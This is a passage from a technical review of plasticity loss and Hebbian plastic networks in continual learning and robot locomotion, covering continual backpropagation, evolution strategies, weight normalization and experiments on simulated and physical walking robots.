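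A new network has none of these problems, because it starts with small random weights. In *Continual Backprop*, Dohare, Sutton and Mahmood (2021) argued that ordinary training benefits from this randomness only at the start. In one test, a network with five hidden units predicted the output of a larger network while one of the input bits flipped every 10,000 examples. Its error first fell and then rose, and with ReLU units it finished worse than a predictor with no hidden units.

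Backward transfer cannot detect loss of plasticity, because it measures success on old tasks. Suppose a simulated ant earns a reward of 4,000 on each of its first ten surfaces but only 1,000 on the twentieth, despite equal practice. Its network has lost plasticity even if the ant can still walk perfectly on the first ten. Its result on the twentieth surface should be compared with that of a new network trained on that surface alone.

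### Continual backpropagation

Continual backpropagation gives each hidden unit a utility, which estimates how much the unit currently contributes to the next layer. Jučas (2025), in *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation*, gives the formula as

u_i ← η u_i + (1 − η) |h_i| Σ_k |w_ik|

Here h_i is the unit's activity, w_ik is its outgoing weight to unit k, and η is usually 0.99, so the utility mostly reflects the last hundred or so updates. A unit with an activity of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. The 2021 version also subtracted the unit's average activity and divided by the size of its incoming weights, which favored units that could still change quickly.

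After each ordinary gradient update, the algorithm does the following:

1. Update every unit's utility.
2. Set aside units that are too new to judge. For the ant, these are units less than 1,000 updates old.
3. Select a small fraction of the remaining units, those with the lowest utility. For the ant, the fraction is 0.0001 per update.
4. Give the selected units new random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero.
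5. Reset their utility and age to zero.

In a layer of 256 units, this replaces one unit about every 40 updates. PPO makes 160 updates per round, so each layer gets about four new units per round. A new unit does not disturb the network at first because its outgoing weights are zero. Its utility is also zero, so without the waiting period the algorithm would immediately replace it.

Dohare and colleagues first tried this on an ant in a different simulator, where friction changed every 10 million steps and varied over a much wider range. PPO's performance fell sharply. Weight decay helped a lot, but only continual backpropagation kept the ant walking as well as it had at the start.

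### A dispute about exploration noise

The rerun by Grieco and colleagues challenges this ranking. To explore, PPO adds random noise to the torques, and training adjusts the noise's standard deviation, σ. Let μ be the network's intended torque and a the torque after the noise. The gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to μ is

(a − μ) / σ²

The difference a − μ is typically about as large as σ, so the gradient is about 1/σ. The curvature, which determines the largest safe step, grows as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient grows about tenfold and the curvature a hundredfold.

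In the rerun, σ shrank under standard PPO as the ant's reward collapsed, but stayed larger under weight decay and continual backpropagation. Grieco and colleagues then trained standard PPO but made σ follow the values recorded under weight decay. The ant did about as well as with weight decay. When they tested the final policies without noise, continual backpropagation scored 20% lower than either weight decay or PPO with the copied σ values.

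Their conclusion that σ alone can fully explain why the remedies work goes too far. They did not run the equivalent test with the σ values from continual backpropagation, and its weight decay was only a tenth as strong as in the runs with weight decay alone, so the 20% gap may not be due to replacing units. Shrinking the learning rate along with σ also prevented the collapse, but the ant then earned only a little over 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the successful methods. Networks that classify images also lose plasticity, although they have no exploration noise. Still, the rerun makes it doubtful that replacing units helps the ant more than weight decay does.

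Exploration noise also mattered for a robot arm. Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated seven-jointed arm to reach for targets, then locked its base joint and continued training. Resetting σ to its initial value let the arm adapt within 100 rounds, although the reset did not change the network's weights. On the physical arm, over 50 targets, the policy trained with the reset scored 0.045 on average, where a perfect reach scores 0.1. Policies trained without it scored about −0.01. They tested only one policy per method on the physical arm, so the result gives little evidence of how much training runs vary.

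### The comparison with new neurons

Replacing units resembles neurogenesis, the birth of new neurons. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) describes neurogenesis as one way the brain reorganizes itself for new information, throughout life but mostly early in development. In both, new units add capacity for learning without the old ones having to change.

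The resemblance is limited. Continual backpropagation keeps the network the same size, so each new unit must replace an old one. It also replaces all of a unit's connections at once, whereas synapses in the brain can form and disappear individually. The 2021 paper justified the method by the benefits of random starting weights, not by biology.

### Skills erased by replacement

The utility formula uses only recent activity, so it cannot distinguish a useless unit from one that contributes nothing to the current task but is essential for an old one. If an ant has walked on ice for a million steps, units that matter only on rough ground may look useless.

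In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Jučas measured how much continual backpropagation forgets, using digits with rearranged pixels, as in the first tests of EWC, instead of a robot. The network trained on 2,500 such tasks in turn, returning to the first task every 100 tasks. Continual backpropagation forgot more than all four alternatives: plain gradient descent, Adam, weight decay, and shrink and perturb, which shrinks all weights and adds noise. Even after 25 repetitions of the first task, the network retained it no better. Plain gradient descent and Adam forgot less but were much worse at learning new tasks.

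The choice of units seems to be part of the problem. Lowering η bases the utility on even fewer examples, which should make the choice more erratic, yet it reduced forgetting. One possible explanation is that the usual formula is good at finding units that the current task does not need, and that these often store old skills.

Jučas also tested three milder versions. The first shrinks a unit's weights and adds noise to them instead of replacing the unit. This greatly improved memory but noticeably reduced plasticity. The second, which replaces units only in the first hidden layer, helped only when replacement was very rare. The third resets each of a selected unit's weights with 50% probability. It learned new tasks as well as the original method and forgot slightly less.

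Robots may forget less than these digit classifiers, because a gait that works on one surface is often useful on another. But preserving plasticity can also increase forgetting in simulated control tasks. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, compared PPO with three variants designed to preserve plasticity, one of which resets dormant units. Each variant forgot more than PPO in over half of the 18 settings.

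### Longer runs and gentler resets

McCutcheon and colleagues trained a version of the ant for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million. With Adam alone, it walked well at first but ended with an average reward below zero. Dormant units accumulated faster after 200 to 300 million steps, when the reward was falling.

Fully resetting units did not reliably prevent a collapse, defined here as a lasting drop of at least 4,000 in reward. The ant collapsed in more than 40% of the runs with Adam alone and with each full-reset method, including continual backpropagation. But continual backpropagation kept the share of dormant units nearly constant, so dormant units cannot be the only cause. McCutcheon and colleagues blame the sudden changes that full resets make to a network.

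Their alternative moves each unit's incoming weights W a small part of the way toward new random values ξ:

W ← (1 − r) W + r ξ

It also shrinks the outgoing weights by the same fraction r. By default r is at most 1.5%, and smaller for units that are learning actively. None of the 15 runs with this method collapsed.

Gradient descent, rather than changing tasks, may cause units to go dormant. Nisioti and colleagues also trained networks with evolution strategies, which try random variations of the weights and move toward those that score best. Dormant units did not accumulate in these networks, and evolution strategies gave the best balance between learning and remembering in eight of the 18 settings. No reinforcement-learning method was clearly best in any. However, PPO and its variants reached higher rewards on the simulated running robot, even when its task never changed.

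The sudden changes in friction may also exaggerate the problem. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) calls abrupt task changes artificial and finds that networks can stay plastic when conditions change gradually. PPO still performed poorly when Chua and colleagues gradually changed the mass of a simulated body, but this alone does not show that the network had lost plasticity.

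### Large pretrained models

Large language models can lose plasticity too, but slowly. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained GPT-style models on a repeating cycle of languages and tested how well they then learned Vietnamese. At every size tested, the earlier training helped at first and eventually hurt, but larger models went through considerably more cycles before it hurt. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming and general questions in turn, and later tasks became only mildly harder to learn.

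The VLA that Hu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning kept both its old skills and its ability to learn. But it learned only five tasks in a row, and the real robot arms that folded towels and hung up cups learned at most ten. If VLAs behave like language models, such sequences are probably too short to reveal a loss of plasticity. A robot that keeps training for years could still lose its ability to learn.

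## A simulated four-legged robot with a damaged leg

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, trained a simulated four-legged robot by searching for rules that changed its network's weights as it walked, rather than for the weights themselves. When they damaged a leg that had always been intact in training, the robot covered 452 units of distance, while a robot with fixed weights covered 68. Fixed weights worked better on the bodies used in training, however, and later experiments suggest that adding memory or training with more noise can provide much of the same robustness.

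### Wheeled robots with changing weights

In a plastic network, the weights keep changing by a local rule while the robot acts. In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, Floreano and Urzelai (2000) evolved such networks for the Khepera, a miniature robot with two motor-driven wheels. The robot had to turn on a lamp at one end of an arena by driving over a switch area at the other end, then wait beneath the lamp. Its score was the share of a 50-second trial spent under the lit lamp. Reaching the switch and then the lamp takes time, so even a robot steered by hand scored only about 0.75.

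Each network had 12 neurons, each connected to every neuron, including itself, for 144 connections in total. A string of bits described the network. For each neuron, it specified one of four Hebbian rules and one of four learning rates, which applied to all the neuron's incoming connections, and the sign of its outgoing connections. The string did not specify the weights, which started each trial at small random values and changed ten times a second. In each generation, the 20 best of 100 strings became the parents of the next 100, with random mutations and exchanges of bits.

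The simplest of the four rules was

change in w = η (1 − w) x y

Here x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, between 0 and 1, and η is the learning rate. The factor 1 − w keeps the weight w from exceeding 1. With η = 0.3 and activities of 0.8 and 0.5, a weight of 0 gains 0.12 in one step, but a weight of 0.9 gains only 0.012. The other three rules can also weaken a connection, for example when only one of the two neurons is active.

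After 200 generations in simulation, the best plastic networks scored about 0.6 and the best networks with evolved fixed weights about 0.5. The plastic robots drove fairly straight to the switch and then to the lamp, while the fixed-weight robots kept looping around the arena. The comparison was not quite even, because evolution had to search strings of 720 bits for the fixed-weight networks but only 60 bits for the plastic ones. But when Floreano and Urzelai added a bit to each neuron that selected either fixed weights or a plastic rule, evolution increasingly selected the plastic rule.

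Urzelai and Floreano (2001), in *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, tested the evolved networks in conditions they had not evolved in. Some tests used gray and black walls, which the robot detects later because they reflect less infrared light. The plastic robots still completed the task, but none of the fixed-weight robots did. Fixed-weight networks also lost more performance than plastic ones when moved from simulation to a physical Khepera, and when moved to the Koala, a much larger robot with six wheels and longer-range sensors. When the lamp and the switch were in new places, the plastic robots lost about 25% of their score and the fixed-weight robots about 65%.

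The plastic robots needed their weights to keep changing. When Urzelai and Floreano froze one robot's weights at their average values, its score fell to zero. They also froze the weights at particular moments during a trial. With the weights from the moment the lamp came on, the robot drove toward the lamp instead of the stripe that marked the switch. The weights thus reflected which stage of the task the robot had reached. Urzelai and Floreano did not call this "learning" because they had no evidence that the robots acquired new knowledge or skills.

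### A rule for every connection

The network that Najarro and Risi used for the four-legged robot has 12,288 connections. It takes in 28 numbers describing the body's position and motion, passes them through hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and outputs commands for eight joints. At every time step, each weight changes by

Δw = η (A o_i o_j + B o_i + C o_j + D)

Here o_i is the activity of the sending unit and o_j that of the receiving unit. Researchers call this the ABCD rule. Every connection has its own A, B, C, D and learning rate η, which makes 61,440 parameters to train.

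Suppose a connection has η = 0.1, A = 1, B = −0.2, C = 0.4 and D = 0.1, and the activities are 0.8 for the sending unit and −0.5 for the receiving unit. The four terms are −0.4, −0.16, −0.2 and 0.1, which add up to −0.66. Multiplying by η gives a change of −0.066. A weight of 0.05 would become −0.016, so a connection can change sign, which was impossible in the wheeled robots.

The A term is the usual Hebbian rule. With a positive A, the weight rises when the two activities have the same sign and falls when they have opposite signs. The B and C terms each depend on only one of the two units, and D changes the weight by the same amount at every step. When Najarro and Risi tried simpler versions of the rule on a car-racing task, only the version with just the A term failed.

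The formula does not include the current weight, so the rule does not limit how large a weight can grow. Najarro and Risi left the walking robot's weights unbounded, but later versions of the method rescale the weights after each change.

### Evolution strategies

Najarro and Risi found the coefficients with evolution strategies, adapting an algorithm from Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Let h be the list of all the coefficients. Each generation has three steps:

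1. Draw n random lists of noise, ε_1 to ε_n, each as long as h. The entries come from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Test each variant h + σε_i and record its total reward F_i. For the walking robot, there were 500 variants per generation, σ started at 0.1, and the reward was the average distance walked on two bodies.
3. Move h toward the variants that scored well:

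h ← h + (α / nσ) Σ F_i ε_i

As an invented example, let h be a single coefficient with the value 1, and let σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. Noise of +1 and −1 gives two variants, 1.1 and 0.9, which score 3 and 2. Multiplying each score by its noise and adding the results gives 3 − 2 = 1. Since α/(nσ) is 0.05, h rises to 1.05. The score increases by 1 point over the distance of 0.2 between the variants, and h moves toward the higher score in proportion to that slope.

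Unlike PPO, evolution strategies add noise to the parameters instead of the robot's actions, and they need only one score per trial. This suits a plastic network because it avoids calculating a gradient through a thousand successive weight changes. But evolution strategies need many trials. When Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) repeated the walking experiment in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, training took about 500 generations, or 250,000 variants of the rules.

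### Random weights and no reward while walking

Every trial began with new random weights between −0.1 and 0.1, so a set of rules could score well consistently only if it turned almost any of these starting weights into a network that could walk. The knowledge gained in training is therefore in the rules rather than the starting weights. Evolving the starting weights along with the rules did not make training more efficient.

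The reward changes only the coefficients, and only between trials. During a trial, the sensor readings determine the units' activities, the activities change the weights, and the weights determine how the legs move, which changes the next readings. A shorter leg produces different readings, so the weights develop differently even though the robot receives no signal that anything is wrong.

For the same reason, the robot cannot adapt to a new goal. If an engineer started rewarding it for walking backward, the rules would still produce forward motion, because they receive no reward signal during a trial. Palm and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward modulate the synaptic changes, as it does in some other plastic networks.

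### Results on the road and on four legs

In the car-racing task, a network controls the steering, accelerator and brake from an 84-by-84-pixel color image. The first layers, which filter the image, keep fixed weights, and the 91,328 connections after them are plastic. The car earns up to 1,000 points for covering the whole track and loses 0.1 points per frame. Over 100 trials on randomly generated tracks, the plastic network averaged 872 points, compared with 711 for a fixed-weight network trained by the same method. In earlier work, an agent trained with PPO had reached 865 and one with an attention mechanism 914.

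The plastic network's advantage in car racing did not hold up well when Palm and colleagues trained networks on variations of the task with more or less friction, or with a constant sideways force on the car. The fixed-weight network scored higher in four of the five conditions, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between trials.

For the walking robot, training alternated between an intact body and one with a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi then damaged the left front leg instead. The average distances over 100 trials of 1,000 time steps were:

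| Body | In training | Plastic network | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

With the plastic network, the robot with the unfamiliar damage walked 43% as far as the intact robot, compared with 4% for the fixed-weight network. But the intact robot walked only about two-thirds as far with the plastic network as with the fixed-weight network.

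Najarro and Risi suggest that the plastic network may have walked less far because it needed time to learn in each trial, or because it had more parameters to optimize and needed longer training. The learning time can explain only a little of the difference. When they froze the weights partway through a trial, 30 to 80 time steps of weight changes, at most 8% of the trial, were enough for the robot to walk well.

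The researchers also set a third of the weights to zero in the middle of a trial. The robot slowed briefly, and the rules rebuilt a working set of weights within a few time steps. In another test, they locked the network's outputs for 100 time steps, and the robot was walking well again about 50 time steps after they unlocked them. A robot with a fixed-weight network might also resume walking after its outputs were unlocked, but the network could not restore erased weights.

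### One unfamiliar injury

The leg experiment is a narrow test of adaptation because it used a simulated robot with a single unfamiliar injury, the mirror image of one from training. In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) later tested a plastic network on a physical walking robot.

The distances in the table also come from the best networks for each body in a single training run. Najarro and Risi report that plastic networks varied widely in performance on the unfamiliar body and that some did not generalize to it. Selecting the best one after the test makes the method look more reliable than it is. However, no fixed-weight network from any run solved the task with the unfamiliar body, so the plastic networks' advantage is probably real. Najarro and Risi expected reliable generalization to require training on many randomly damaged bodies.

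Another problem is that the fixed-weight network had no memory, so it could not use what had happened earlier in the trial to identify which leg was damaged. A recurrent network can do this without changing its weights, because it feeds some of its activity back into itself at the next step. Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2003), in *Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and Without Adaptive Synapses*, had already found that evolving recurrent networks with fixed weights can be more effective than evolving networks with changing ones.

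Palm and colleagues made this comparison with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common kind of recurrent network. They trained the walker on four bodies and tested it on a fifth, whose front legs were 50% longer than normal. On the fifth body, the plastic network walked an average distance of 364, the LSTM 314 and the fixed-weight network without memory 202. The standard deviations were between 115 and 174, so the plastic network's lead over the LSTM is weak evidence that it performs better. The LSTM walked farther than the plastic network on all four training bodies. Much of the apparent advantage of changing weights in the original experiment may therefore come from retaining information during a trial.

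In March 2026, Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano repeated the leg test on a broader scale in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*. They trained simulated walkers on an intact body and on bodies with either front leg shortened, then tested them with either rear leg shortened. Over 15 training runs, networks trained with PPO walked considerably farther on the familiar bodies and plastic networks did better on the unfamiliar ones, the same pattern as in 2020. The plastic networks trained for six billion steps and the PPO networks for one billion. The leg test again included no network with memory.

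Dittrich and colleagues also question whether such networks are learning. In a simulated running robot, the weights rose and fell in time with the gait, and the robot could no longer move once the weights stopped changing. They conclude that evolution had tuned the weights and the body into a single rhythmic system instead of producing a way to learn. Their conclusion fits the wheeled robot that failed with frozen weights, but not the original four-legged robot, which could walk with weights frozen after 80 steps. With slower, averaged updates, the running robot's weights could also settle at constant values, and freezing them then did little harm. In the leg test, however, the weights kept oscillating even with slower updates.

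### Fewer rules than connections

When each connection has its own rule, the rules can encode a fixed set of weights. If A, B and C are zero everywhere and η is 0.1, a connection with D = 0.1 gains 0.5 in 50 steps, and one with D = −0.05 loses 0.25, whatever the robot senses. Training could use the D terms to build almost any chosen set of weights from a random start. The network would appear to learn to walk, but it would construct the same controller every time. The evolved rules do use the units' activities, but they could still be overfitted, meaning too closely tailored to the bodies used in training.

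Animals have less room for this kind of memorization because a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a large brain. Neuroscientists call this constraint the genomic bottleneck. Floreano and Urzelai's wheeled robots had a similar constraint, since all the connections into a neuron shared one rule.

Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, made connections in the four-legged robot's network share learning rules. They started with a separate rule for each of the 12,288 connections. At intervals during evolution, they grouped rules with similar coefficients, replaced each group with a single rule and continued training. This left 384 rules, each shared by 32 connections on average, and cut the number of trainable coefficients from 61,440 to 1,920. The smaller set of rules made the robot more robust on 30 bodies with leg lengths not included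 in training.

This suggests that the original rules were partly overfitted and that most of their detail was unnecessary. But the count of 1,920 coefficients leaves out the list that assigns each connection to a rule. Choosing one of 384 rules takes about 8.6 bits, so the list holds roughly 105,000 bits. The coefficients would take about 61,000 bits at 32 bits each. With the list included, merging reduces the information needed to describe the network about twelvefold instead of 32-fold.

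Starting with a small number of rules did not work. Palm and colleagues tried to learn 384 shared rules and their assignment to connections together, and the robot hardly moved. Fewer rules did no better. Their best result, after changing the optimizer, was a distance of 555 on the intact body, compared with 928 for a network with separate rules. They write that it is hard to improve a rule before knowing which connections will use it, and hard to assign connections before the rules are any good. Merging avoids this problem by starting with rules that already work. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021), which reduces the number of rules in another way, objects that merging takes more computation and is harder to scale up.

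Pedersen and Risi also found that fixed-weight networks trained with noise added to their sensor readings were about as robust as the plastic ones. Noise makes it harder for a network to depend on exact details of the training bodies, so it can reduce overfitting, much as sharing rules does. The fixed-weight robot that managed only 68 units with its damaged leg had trained without added noise, so its failure may have come from both overfitting and its inability to change its weights.

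## Walking robots modeled on a beetle and a gecko

Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) transferred evolved Hebbian rules from simulation to two physical walking robots, one modeled on a dung beetle and the other on a gecko. The physical beetle robot walked at about 7 centimeters per second with a plastic network, but barely moved with a fixed-weight network or a network with memory. Tests on simulated robots suggest that the changing weights mostly help produce the stepping rhythm. The evolved rules store the walking skill, and the method does not protect them when training moves on to another skill.

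### Three kinds of network

The beetle robot has 18 joints, three on each of its six legs, and the gecko robot has 16. For the beetle, Leung and colleagues compared a fixed-weight network, a Hebbian network and a recurrent network with memory (LSTM):

| Network | Parameters set by evolution | Numbers that change as the robot walks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 4,352 | 0 |
| Hebbian | 21,760 | 4,352 |
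| LSTM | 22,686 | 120 |

The Hebbian network has 4,352 weights that change during a trial. Each weight has five evolved parameters (A, B, C, D and a learning rate), for a total of 21,760. The LSTM has about as many evolved parameters, but its weights stay fixed during a trial. The 120 numbers that do change are its memory of the trial so far.

Leung and colleagues used evolution strategies to train each kind of network five times. Each run tested 1,024 variants in each of 500 generations. The simulated ground was always flat. Engineers often randomize conditions in the simulator to prepare a policy for a real robot, but Leung and colleagues did not, so the real beetle robot was out-of-distribution for every network.

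They then ran the best three networks of each kind on the real robot for 20 seconds. At 7 centimeters per second, a robot covers about 1.4 meters in that time.

The LSTM's failure is more surprising, because an LSTM had nearly matched a plastic network on an unfamiliar body in Palm and colleagues' simulations. Leung and colleagues suspect overfitting, and connect it to the ratio of evolved parameters to changing ones, which is 5 to 1 in the Hebbian network and 189 to 1 in the LSTM. Pedersen and Risi's work gives this idea some support, since their simulated robot became more robust when many connections shared a rule and the number of evolved parameters fell. But the fixed-weight network on the beetle had by far the fewest evolved parameters and still failed, so their number alone cannot explain the failures.

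The comparison was fair in that all three types of network had the same kind of training, but it left out the strongest competitors. None of the networks had randomized training, which might have helped the fixed-weight network and the LSTM more than the Hebbian one, and no network trained by gradient descent ran on the robot. With three networks of each type, the result is good evidence that plasticity helped under this training, but weak evidence that an engineer should prefer it.

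### The gecko robot

Leung and colleagues tested the gecko robot over a distance of 1 meter, with five trials in each condition. It walked at about 12 centimeters per second on flat ground, about 6 on uneven ground, and 4 to 5 with one or two legs locked. Its training had included neither uneven ground nor locked legs.

Only the Hebbian network ran on the gecko, so these speeds can't be compared with those of a fixed-weight network. A fixed-weight network might have failed, as it did on the beetle, or it might have slowed by a similar amount, since rough ground and a stiff leg would slow almost any walker. The trials show that a plastic network can cope with such changes, but not how much its plasticity helps.

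### Why Hebbian weights run away

A Hebbian network's weights must be limited in some way before it can control a robot for long. Suppose a connection follows the plain rule Δw = ηxy, where η = 0.1, the input x is always 1, and the receiving unit's activity is y = wx. The weight grows by 10% at every step. Starting from 0.1, it exceeds 1 after 25 steps and 10 after 49. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, compare this feedback to the shriek that builds up when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker.

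The networks in these robots usually pass each unit's summed input through tanh, which keeps the activity between −1 and 1. This prevents the explosive growth, but weights can still grow steadily. With both activities at 1, the weight in the example would gain 0.1 per step and reach 100 after a thousand steps. The D term in the ABCD rule can make a weight grow even when both units are inactive.

Large weights make a unit act like a switch, with its activity close to either −1 or 1. An input of 0.5 gives an activity of 0.46, but an input of 5 gives 0.9999, and increasing the input further makes no visible difference. Ferigo, Iacca and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Hebbian Learning Rules in Voxel-based Soft Robots*, saw this happen in simulated robots made of soft blocks that expand and contract. The weights started at zero and kept spreading out throughout each 60-second trial. The units'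 activities piled up at −1 and 1, but the robots still moved well.

### Dividing by the largest weight

Leung and colleagues restrain the weights by dividing them by the largest one. Dittrich and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, use the same method in their Hebbian Attractor Networks and apply it to each layer after every update:

w_ij ← w_ij / max |w|

The maximum is the largest absolute value in the layer. Dividing by it turns weights of 0.5, −2 and 1 into 0.25, −1 and 0.5. This preserves the ratios between the weights and keeps every weight between −1 and 1, however long the robot walks. The division can also enlarge weights. If a network starts with weights below 0.1, every layer contains a weight of 1 or −1 after the first update.

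Leung and colleagues also examined dividing the weights by their standard deviation. This fixes the weights' overall spread, but a single weight can still be many times larger than the rest.

Dittrich and colleagues measured the effect on the half-cheetah, a simulated runner with one front leg and one back leg. Its average reward was about 3,370 without normalization and 6,385 with it. They also tried limiting the size of each weight change, which did less well. Another alternative, Oja's rule, subtracts a term that grows with the weight and with the receiving unit's activity:

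Δw = η (xy − y²w)

In the earlier example, where x = 1 and y = w, the weight stops growing at w = 1 because the two terms are then equal. On the half-cheetah, Oja's rule kept the weights bounded, but they drifted without settling, and the reward was lower than with normalization.

Dividing by the largest weight at every update resembles synaptic scaling in animals, in which all the synapses onto a neuron grow or shrink by the same fraction. According to Zenke and Gerstner, however, scaling in living neurons takes hours to days, whereas models normalize their weights within seconds or less. They argue that brains must have additional, faster ways to restrain Hebbian change.

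### Weights that repeat with each step

As the beetle robot walked, its weights went through a repeating cycle. A simplified layer with two weights shows how normalization can produce such a cycle. Suppose a gait alternates between two phases. The first weight's rule adds 0.5 in both phases, while the second's adds 0.6 in one phase and subtracts 0.2 in the other.

Without normalization, both weights grow. Starting from zero, they reach 50 and 20 after 100 steps, and 50.5 and 20.6 after one more. That last step raises the ratio of the second weight to the first only from 0.40 to 0.41, because each change is now small compared with the weights.

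With normalization, the first weight rises to 1.5 at each step, and dividing by 1.5 brings it back to 1. The second weight goes from 0.24 to (0.24 + 0.6)/1.5 = 0.56, then back to (0.56 − 0.2)/1.5 = 0.24. Each change remains large relative to the weights, and the second weight keeps swinging with the gait for as long as the robot walks. In a real network, the weights also affect the changes, because they influence the units' activity, so the cycles are more complicated.

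*Attractoring-based locomotion* describes regular walking as a limit cycle of the body and its controller together, meaning a repeating motion that the system returns to after a small disturbance. The paper distinguishes two sources of the rhythm. The internal source is a central pattern generator, a neural circuit that produces a rhythm by itself. The other is a sensory loop, in which each movement changes what the robot senses, which triggers the next movement.

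In *Nature's All‐in‐One*, Leung, Gorb and Manoonpong (2024) had earlier controlled a beetle-like robot, apparently the same one, with a central pattern generator for each leg, coupled so that the legs moved in groups of three. The robot rolled balls 60 centimeters wide at 10 to 20 centimeters per second, with its front legs on the ground and the other four on the ball. That is faster than the plastic network's 7 centimeters per second, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Such a controller should keep moving the legs even in the air, because its rhythm does not depend on contact with the ground.

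The robot with the plastic network stopped stepping when the researchers lifted it, which suggests that its rhythm depended on feedback from the ground. When the robot walks, each step changes the forces on the legs and therefore the sensor readings, the units' activities and the weights, which together produce the next step. Lifting the robot breaks this loop, and the changing weights cannot keep the legs moving without the feedback. The weights are therefore at most one part of the rhythm generator, which also includes the robot's body and the floor.

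### What happens when the weights stop changing

Researchers can test whether weights hold a skill by freezing them partway through a trial. If the robot still performs its task, the frozen weights are a working controller. Najarro and Risi's simulated four-legged robot kept walking after the freeze, but Urzelai and Floreano's wheeled robot failed. Normalization may account for some of this difference, because Ferigo and colleagues got both results with the same robots.

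Ferigo and colleagues tested robots with two body shapes, a biped and a worm, on hilly ground. They saved the weights after every second of a trial, then froze each saved set and tested it in a new trial on unfamiliar hills. Without normalization, weights from the first moments did poorly. Weights saved after about 5 seconds worked well for the worm, and the biped's became reliable after 10 to 20 seconds. With normalization, the robots moved equally well or better while their weights were changing, but their speed was close to zero with frozen weights, regardless of when the weights were saved.

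The two-weight example suggests why. Without normalization, the balance between the weights stops changing after a while, and units that act as switches respond to little else. Freezing such weights loses almost nothing. Normalized weights at any moment belong to one phase of the gait, so freezing them leaves the robot with a controller for only part of a step. (Ferigo and colleagues normalized the weights into each neuron separately and used a different measure of size, but the reasoning is the same.)

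The robots without normalization kept their skill after learning stopped, which shows that their weights had come to hold a working controller. Ferigo and colleagues say these robots truly learned, which is a generous use of the word because the rules may build much the same controller every time, as was possible with the four-legged robot. The test therefore doesn't show that the robot's experience contributed much to the controller.

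When Dittrich and colleagues paused the weight changes in a simulated half-cheetah, a running robot with normalized weights, it could no longer move. Its weights and motor commands had been oscillating at the same frequencies, about 4 and 8 cycles per second. The beetle's weights were also normalized and cyclic, so the beetle would probably stop moving too if its weights were frozen.

### Making the weights settle

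Normalized weights can also settle instead of oscillating. In the two-weight example, suppose the rule used activity averaged over both phases of the gait and so added 0.2 to the second weight every time. The weight would settle at 0.4, because (0.4 + 0.2)/1.5 = 0.4. Dittrich and colleagues call this a fixed-point attractor, a set of weights that the network moves toward and then keeps.

They tried two ways to reach one. The half-cheetah's network issues commands 20 times a second, and they let the weights change less often than that. They also replaced each unit's current activity in the rule with its average over the last M time steps. The next table gives the share of trials in which the weights settled:

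| Time steps averaged (M) | 1 update per second | 5 per second | 10 per second | 20 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no averaging) | 99.9% | 64.4% | 21.9% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 81.7% | 55.0% | 36.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 94.4% | 75.7% | 66.0% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 92.9% |

Weights that change once a second cannot follow a gait of four cycles per second, so evolution has to produce rules that build a controller able to run without relying on those changes. The slowest updates lowered the reward, but averaging over at least four time steps made the drop smaller.

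The percentages overstate how stable the weights became. Dittrich and colleagues counted weights as settled if, after the first twentieth of a trial, they changed at less than 90% of their earlier rate, so weights that slowed by only 15% would count. In the half-cheetah they examined closely, though, the weights changed sharply at the start and then hardly changed.

Dittrich and colleagues evolved controllers for a simulated Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. They used a stricter test, counting weights as settled only if late changes were less than 40% as fast as early ones. The robot walked steadily in 22 of 30 training runs with fast updates and in 25 of 30 with slow, averaged ones. The weights settled in only 9 of those 25 runs and kept oscillating in the other 16.

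### How much the changing weights help

Dittrich and colleagues also compared the plastic networks with other controllers on three simulated bodies. Hopper has one leg, and Walker has two. The slow version in this table updated its weights at every fourth time step and averaged activity over ten steps. The figures are average rewards:

| Controller | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
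| Plastic, not normalized | 2,466 | 3,370 | 3,033 |
| Plastic, normalized, fast updates | 3,713 | 6,385 | 4,533 |
| Plastic, normalized, slow updates | 4,100 | 7,394 | 4,047 |
| Evolved fixed weights | 4,186 | 3,169 | 4,311 |
| Evolved recurrent network | 3,677 | 4,455 | 4,066 |
| PPO | 4,069 | 9,645 | 7,948 |

The plastic networks clearly outperform the other evolved networks only on the half-cheetah. On Hopper and Walker, the best plastic and fixed-weight results differ by less than the uncertainty in their averages. PPO did far better on the half-cheetah and Walker, but it used a larger network. When Dittrich and colleagues gave it only 16 hidden units, as in the plastic networks, its reward on the half-cheetah fell to 3,723. Plasticity seems to help a very small network perform better. This could matter on a robot with little computing power, but most robots can run a larger network.

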